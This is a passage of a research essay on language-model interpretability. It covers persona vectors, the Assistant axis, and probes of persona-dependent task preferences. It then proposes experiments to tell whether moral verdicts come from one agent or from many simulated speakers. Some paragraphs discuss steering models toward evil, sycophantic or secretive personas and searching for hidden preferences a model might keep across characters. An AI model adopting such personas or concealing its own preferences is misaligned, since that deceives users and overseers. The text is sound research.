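Armstrong's signal for carry-over was one direction in a network's internal state, and other researchers have looked for directions that correspond to characters and their traits. A persona vector is a direction that separates states in which the model shows some trait, such as malice or flattery, from states in which it doesn't. Another direction, the Assistant axis, separates a chatbot's default character from the others it can play. Researchers can measure where a run lies along such a direction, and can push the network along it to see whether its behaviour changes.

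Marks and colleagues review evidence that models use the same internal representations for the Assistant as for characters in their training text. For example, some features respond strongly when people in ordinary documents are being sarcastic, secretive or sycophantic. When researchers activated those features artificially, the Assistant behaved the same way. This seems to support comparing the Assistant with those characters, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot's moral verdicts come from one character or several.

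The closest experiment to this question is about preferences between tasks. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open models choose between pairs of tasks, drawn from a pool of 6,000 that ranged from mathematics to harmful requests. From these choices they calculated a score for how much the default Assistant favoured each task, then trained a simple probe to predict that score from the network's internal state. On new tasks, the predicted scores correlated with the real ones at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

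The researchers then told the model to play other characters. An evil persona's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's. If the probe had learned only what the Assistant likes, its predictions should have had a similar correlation with the evil persona's choices. The correlation was instead +0.24. In Gemma, the probe rated harmful responses well below harmless ones when the Assistant gave the responses, but above harmless ones when the evil persona gave them. A comparison probe that used only the content of the text did not show this reversal.

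Pushing Gemma's internal state along the same direction also changed what the personas chose. Across six personas, the average chance of choosing a task rose from about 5% when the researchers pushed against it to about 95% when they pushed in its favour. With open-ended requests, the same push could make the evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian.

So these models seem to have a partly shared way of representing what the current character favours, and the character determines its content. This fits a network that can play many speakers better than it fits a single hidden agent that keeps its own preferences whichever character it plays. Gilg and colleagues looked for such preferences and found no clear evidence of them. But failing to find them with one kind of probe is only weak evidence that they don't exist. The sharing was also incomplete, since each probe was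 biased towards the persona it was trained on.

The experiment doesn't decide between our two accounts, because the researchers assigned the characters. They combined many choices into a single score for each task, so their analysis would give the Assistant one set of preferences whether one character or a crowd of similar assistants had made the choices. The experiment also measured preferences between tasks, which may work differently from verdicts on other people's acts.

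### Results that would favour each account

A more direct experiment would use a dilemma on which a model, after reasoning in writing, reaches one verdict in about 70% of runs and the opposite verdict in the rest. The researcher would collect several hundred runs, stop each one just before the verdict, and measure where the model's internal state lies along a set of persona directions. Measuring before the reasoning starts would be uninformative, because every run is in the same state at that point.

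The many-speakers account would gain support if runs about to output "wrong" were closer to a recognisable kind of person, such as a strict rule-follower, than runs about to output "permissible". A run's position should also predict its verdicts on unrelated dilemmas later in the same context, roughly as a person's outlook would. Pushing a run towards the rule-follower should then change many of its verdicts together.

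The one-agent account would gain support if all the runs had the same position along the persona directions and differed only in how they weighed this case. The internal signs of favouring each verdict should be nearly balanced when the reasoning begins to compare them, and a small push should change this verdict without changing the model's views on promises or theft. The account would gain further support if the same balance appeared in the runs where the model chose a compromise.

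These readings also require assumptions, the first of which is about neuron labels. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, recorded which neurons a small model used on 54 moral prompts and relied on another AI system's descriptions of those neurons. About 5% of the recorded neurons had a description related to ethics. The highest-ranking of these was typically third in activity on versions of the trolley problem and ninth on other moral questions. Some of the most active neurons had descriptions related to the setting of the story, such as the mechanism that diverts the trolley.

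Dasdan and colleagues warn against reading much into either figure. The model may spread moral reasoning over neurons with other labels, so a small share of neurons with an ethical label doesn't show that ethics plays a small part. Only an intervention could establish that a highly ranked neuron affects the verdict. A direction that a researcher has labelled "strict rule-follower" is open to the same doubt, since it might track formal language or the topic of medicine.

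Interventions can also disturb unrelated answers, as Armstrong's did. If pushing a run towards the rule-follower changes all its verdicts, the push may have moved the model to a different speaker, or it may have made a single agent stricter about everything. Gilg and colleagues similarly considered whether their direction measured obedience to the persona prompt instead of preference. They argue against this partly because a strong enough push could make the model choose a task that its persona prompt opposed.

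The hardest problem is that the original ambiguity can return inside the network. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to output 1 for an approving persona and 0 for a disapproving one, and it outputs 0.7 when the prompt assigns no persona. The network may be putting a weight of 0.7 on approving speakers, or it may be representing one moderately lenient character, since a single character could also lie 70% of the way from the disapproving persona to the approving one. To choose between these readings, the researcher needs a theory of how internal positions turn into answers, which plays the same role inside the model as a response rule does outside it. The researcher can test this theory on personas whose verdicts and confidence have already been measured, which isn't possible for a response rule for an unseen agent.
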